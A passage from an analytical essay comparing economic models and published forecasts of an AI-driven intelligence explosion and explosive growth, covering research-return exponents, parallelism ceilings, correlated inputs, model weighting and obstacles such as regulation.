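An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient. Past data give little information about the ceiling if, as Trammell thinks, progress has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of ways to coordinate them. If the ceiling stays at 1,000 times today's research labor, the loop runs normally for ten doublings and the growth rate rises fourfold before it starts to fall, which nobody could have predicted from data on the early doublings.

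Projected technological progress can depend heavily on whether additional research effort eventually stops helping. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the whole economy and lets research effort grow fivefold a year for a decade, or almost ten-million-fold in total. Technology then improves about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. If effort beyond 1,000 times the human level added nothing, a rough version of the same calculation would give a four- to fivefold improvement, or about 120 years of progress. The paper also mentions a more gradual alternative to a fixed ceiling, in which AI researchers first take on the work that is easiest to divide, so each further increase in their number helps less.

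Automation could raise the ceiling considerably. Automated researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell thinks a large one-time jump is possible. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example through better research taste. More varied thinking would help too, since copies of one AI system tend to share biases. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, automated researchers think 30 times as fast as people, which shortens sequences of reasoning steps but not training runs.

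Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. Researchers could see the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. METR's earlier NanoGPT test measured how returns fell as agents spent more money, so it does not separate crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The paper behind the essay also suggests studying NanoGPT's past improvements. Researchers could have found them at the same time if they work independently of each other, but probably had to find them in sequence if each builds on the last.

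### Inputs that vary together

Even with the right equation, a simulation must specify which input values tend to occur together. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and β is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The simple loop explodes if λ is larger than β.

| How the draws combine the values | Resulting values of r | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.63, 1.25, 1.25, 2.5 | 75% |
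| High λ with high β | 1.25, 1.25 | 100% |
| High λ with low β | 0.63, 2.5 | 50% |

Every row uses the same separate distributions of λ and β, so checking each distribution against the evidence would not show which share is right. Past growth rates constrain the ratio of λ to β better than they constrain either exponent, which favors pairing high values of λ with high values of β. A model by the economist Gabrovski also gives a theoretical reason to expect the two to be connected. In it, firms choose innovation projects without coordinating, and the same process determines both how much work they duplicate and how much they benefit from earlier ideas.

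Dependence between conditions can change some published results by only a limited amount. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency improves fast enough in 56% of draws and capability in 85%. If those figures are right, the share of draws in which both do must be between 41% and 56%, however the two are related. The reported share is 49%. The possible error grows with the number of conditions. If an explosion required four conditions that each held in 80% of draws, all four would hold in 41% of draws if they were independent, but the share could be anywhere from 20% to 80% depending on how they were related.

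### Equations far outside their data

An intelligence explosion would also take the equations far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. Chan and colleagues point out that tests of these models cover growth of a few percent a year.

Their own illustration shows how much the extrapolation can matter. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If AI does all the research and software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged but lengthen that time to about 2.7 years.

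A λ of 1.40 also implies an implausibly large jump in the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run AI equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold larger workforce would immediately make progress 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues avoid this jump by starting the calculation from today's pace of progress.

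The form of the equation matters as well as its exponents. Ord gives an example of acceleration without a singularity, dA/dt = A log A, which suggests comparing two equations that are hard to tell apart at first. The growth rate of technology is proportional to A^0.1 in one and to 1 + 0.1 ln A in the other.

| Total rise in technology | Growth rate relative to the start, A^0.1 | Growth rate relative to the start, 1 + 0.1 ln A |
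|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000,000,000-fold | 16 | 3.8 |

If technology initially grows at one log point a year, it reaches infinity after ten years under the first equation. Under the second, it rises about 29-million-fold in that time and never reaches infinity. The efficiency of training language models rose about 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over that range, the growth rates in the two equations would differ by less than 30%, far less than published estimates of the rate of progress differ. Varying the exponent across draws would not account for the choice of equation, because every positive exponent in the first equation produces a singularity.

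Researchers who fit more than one equation can at least see how much their estimate depends on the choice of equation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu fit more than one to the same company data, and their main estimates of σ were 2.58 and −0.10. A simulation that drew values only from the margin of error around one of these estimates would have missed the other.

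### Giving weight to other models

A forecaster can respond by dividing weight between models. With 70% weight on a model in which half of the draws explode and 30% on one in which an explosion is impossible, the probability of an explosion is 35%. Leaving out the second model is equivalent to giving it zero weight.

Economists have a serious alternative to idea production functions in which ideas get harder to find. In second-wave models, as Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* calls them, a constant number of researchers can keep improving a product by a steady percentage each year. A larger population develops more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. These models would also explain why growth in rich countries has been steady while research effort has increased enormously.

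The two theories can give different predictions for AI. In one version of the second-wave theory, the production of a given good can improve only up to a maximum rate, however many researchers work on it. After full automation, robots build more robots, and the speed at which they do this rises by at most that rate each year. Suppose output starts growing by 15% a year and the maximum rate is 2%. Growth then takes 35 years to reach 30% and keeps accelerating, but output is finite at every date.

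Trammell also describes a much less plausible version, in which firms have spent most of their research on unnecessary new products. AI researchers who concentrated on a few products could then produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than people.

The evidence is mixed on the theory that ideas get harder to find. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, found that US productivity growth had shown no downward trend since the early 1950s, although the growth rate of research input had fallen to a third of its earlier level. This is hard to explain if steady progress requires steady growth in research. Other studies favor the theory. Trammell thinks it explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher, and worries that AI forecasters rely on it too heavily.

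Adding such a model can lower the probability of one event while raising that of another. With 30% weight on the version that has a maximum rate, the probability of a finite-time singularity falls from 50% to 35%. But growth in that version always accelerates after full automation, so the probability of sustained acceleration rises from 50% to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65%.

New data can change the weights. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as the one METR later estimated at Anthropic. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, a forecaster who had trusted both models equally should lower the first model's weight from 50% to at most 17%. The rival would have predicted the early stages of automation better, but it could still be wrong about what follows.

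Some possibilities are not yet in any calibrated model. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including a shortage of training data and AI skills that help only with AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe their own calibration as "very loose".

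### Agreement between models

The choice between models might seem less important if many of them predict explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find that standard growth models generally predict it once AI can replace people in most or all work. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30%. They give three arguments for their finding.

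The first is the feedback between output and ideas. If AI does all the work, investment can increase labor as well as machines. Growth then accelerates when

r + d > 1

where d is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can increase grow by 1%. With r at 0.32, d has to be above 0.68. It would be 1 if nothing else were scarce, and 0.9 if an input in fixed supply, such as land, accounted for a tenth of production.

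Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument doesn't need better technology. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, investing about 20% of output would be enough for growth above 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, investment would have to take up all output. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. The resulting growth rate is constant, so growth is explosive by their definition but doesn't accelerate.

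Automation could also bring a large one-time gain in output. If people still do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output can rise by a factor of up to 100. If that rise happens within 17 years, growth averages more than 30% a year. If people still do 25% of tasks and σ is a third, output can rise by a factor of at most 8, and the rise has to happen in just under eight years for growth to average 30%.

The agreement is some evidence, because these arguments rest on different accounts of growth. The second would still hold if the idea production function were wrong. But all three assume that AI can do most or all work at low cost and that investment can expand production quickly. If ten models predict an explosion but all depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 70% chance of being true, together they support a probability of about 70%, the same as any one of them alone.

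### Regulation and other obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh the models' agreement against nine objections, judging how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They rate five as "unlikely" to do so (10% to 33% on their scale): regulation, inputs that investment cannot quickly increase, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to use widely, and official statistics that fail to record the growth. They rate the other four, including physical limits and a preference for human services, as "very unlikely" (1% to 10%).

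They expect regulation of AI to resemble that of nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because governments would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI and any agreement to hold it back would be imperfect. They also cite England's failed attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to keep industrial technology from spreading by stopping skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. That history is better evidence about export bans than about domestic rules, such as requirements for human supervision in hospitals and courts, which could slow automation without stopping AI development.

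Slow automation could keep growth below 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold increase in output and think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Spread evenly, that increase means growth of 36% a year over 30 years or 26% over 40. They argue that growth would be uneven, because automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks and bring the largest gains.

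The chance that no objection prevents explosive growth depends on how correlated the objections are. If each "unlikely" objection has a 20% chance of preventing it, each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance that none does is 27%. If the objections overlapped as much as possible, it would be 80%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a positive correlation. For example, if large numbers of intelligent AI systems are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

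They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. These estimates can both be right only if such automation is itself quite likely.

### Which results can be compared

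The table collects the main results and marks the researchers' own probabilities as judgments.

| Source | Event | Held fixed | Full automation assumed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | AI progress accelerates at first | Chips | Yes, of AI research | 58% of draws |
| Davidson and Houlden | Three years of AI progress in one year | Chips | Yes, of AI research | 57% of draws |
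| Forethought | Software loop sustains acceleration | Chips | Yes, of AI research | About 50%, a judgment |
| Eth and Davidson | Software intelligence explosion | Chips | Yes, of AI research | 30% to 60%, a judgment |
| Tadepalli | AI progress eventually keeps accelerating | Chips and human researchers | No | 49% of draws |
| AI Futures Project | Better research taste alone keeps accelerating progress | Chips and experiments | Of coding | 38% of draws |
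| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence within a year of full coding automation | Nothing | Of coding | 26% of draws |
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress becomes ten times as fast | Chips and the exponents | Yes, of AI research | About 1.5 years |
| Davidson's takeoff model | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Nothing | Counts only runs that reach it by 2100 | Median of 2.9 years |
| Davidson and colleagues | Threshold for a singularity | Equal automation shares, σ = 1 | No | 13% of tasks |
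| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity | Automation shares | Only of software research | Within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast scenario | Income becomes infinite | Machines' lead over people | No | Shortly before 2060 |
| GATE, default settings | World economic growth in 2027 | General technology | No | 23% a year |
| Roodman | World output becomes infinite | Growth pattern since 10,000 BCE | No AI in the model | Half of paths by 2047 |
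| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output growth above 30% a year this century | Nothing | Nearly all work | 33% to 66%, a judgment |

The closest match is between Davidson and Houlden's 58% and Forethought's 50%. The 58% requires progress to accelerate only at the start, and the 50% relies partly on the same range for r.

Tadepalli's 49% also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, so the 58% is better compared with the 56% for efficiency alone. The AI Futures Project's 38% covers only one source of acceleration, better research taste, so the lower figure does not necessarily reflect more pessimism about software progress.

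Results about speed are harder to compare. The 57% and the 26% both refer to progress within a single year, but for the 57% that year begins when AI does all AI research, and for the 26% it begins when AI does all coding. The amount of progress required also differs.

Erdil and Besiroglu's range is a forecast of economic growth, unlike the figures for AI research, but it also counts fast growth that does not accelerate. The singularity dates are also based on different starting conditions. The six years begin once AI does all software research, while Jones and Tonetti's simulation begins in 2020, with people doing many tasks.

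A forecaster can adjust a result that assumes full automation by multiplying it by the probability of full automation. For example, if there is a 70% chance that AI automates all AI research by 2035, Davidson and Houlden's 58% becomes about a 41% chance of both that automation and the initial acceleration. This estimate still assumes a fixed stock of chips, no deliberate slowdown and a correct model. The same adjustment would be wrong for Tadepalli's 49%, because that simulation already includes the pace of automation.
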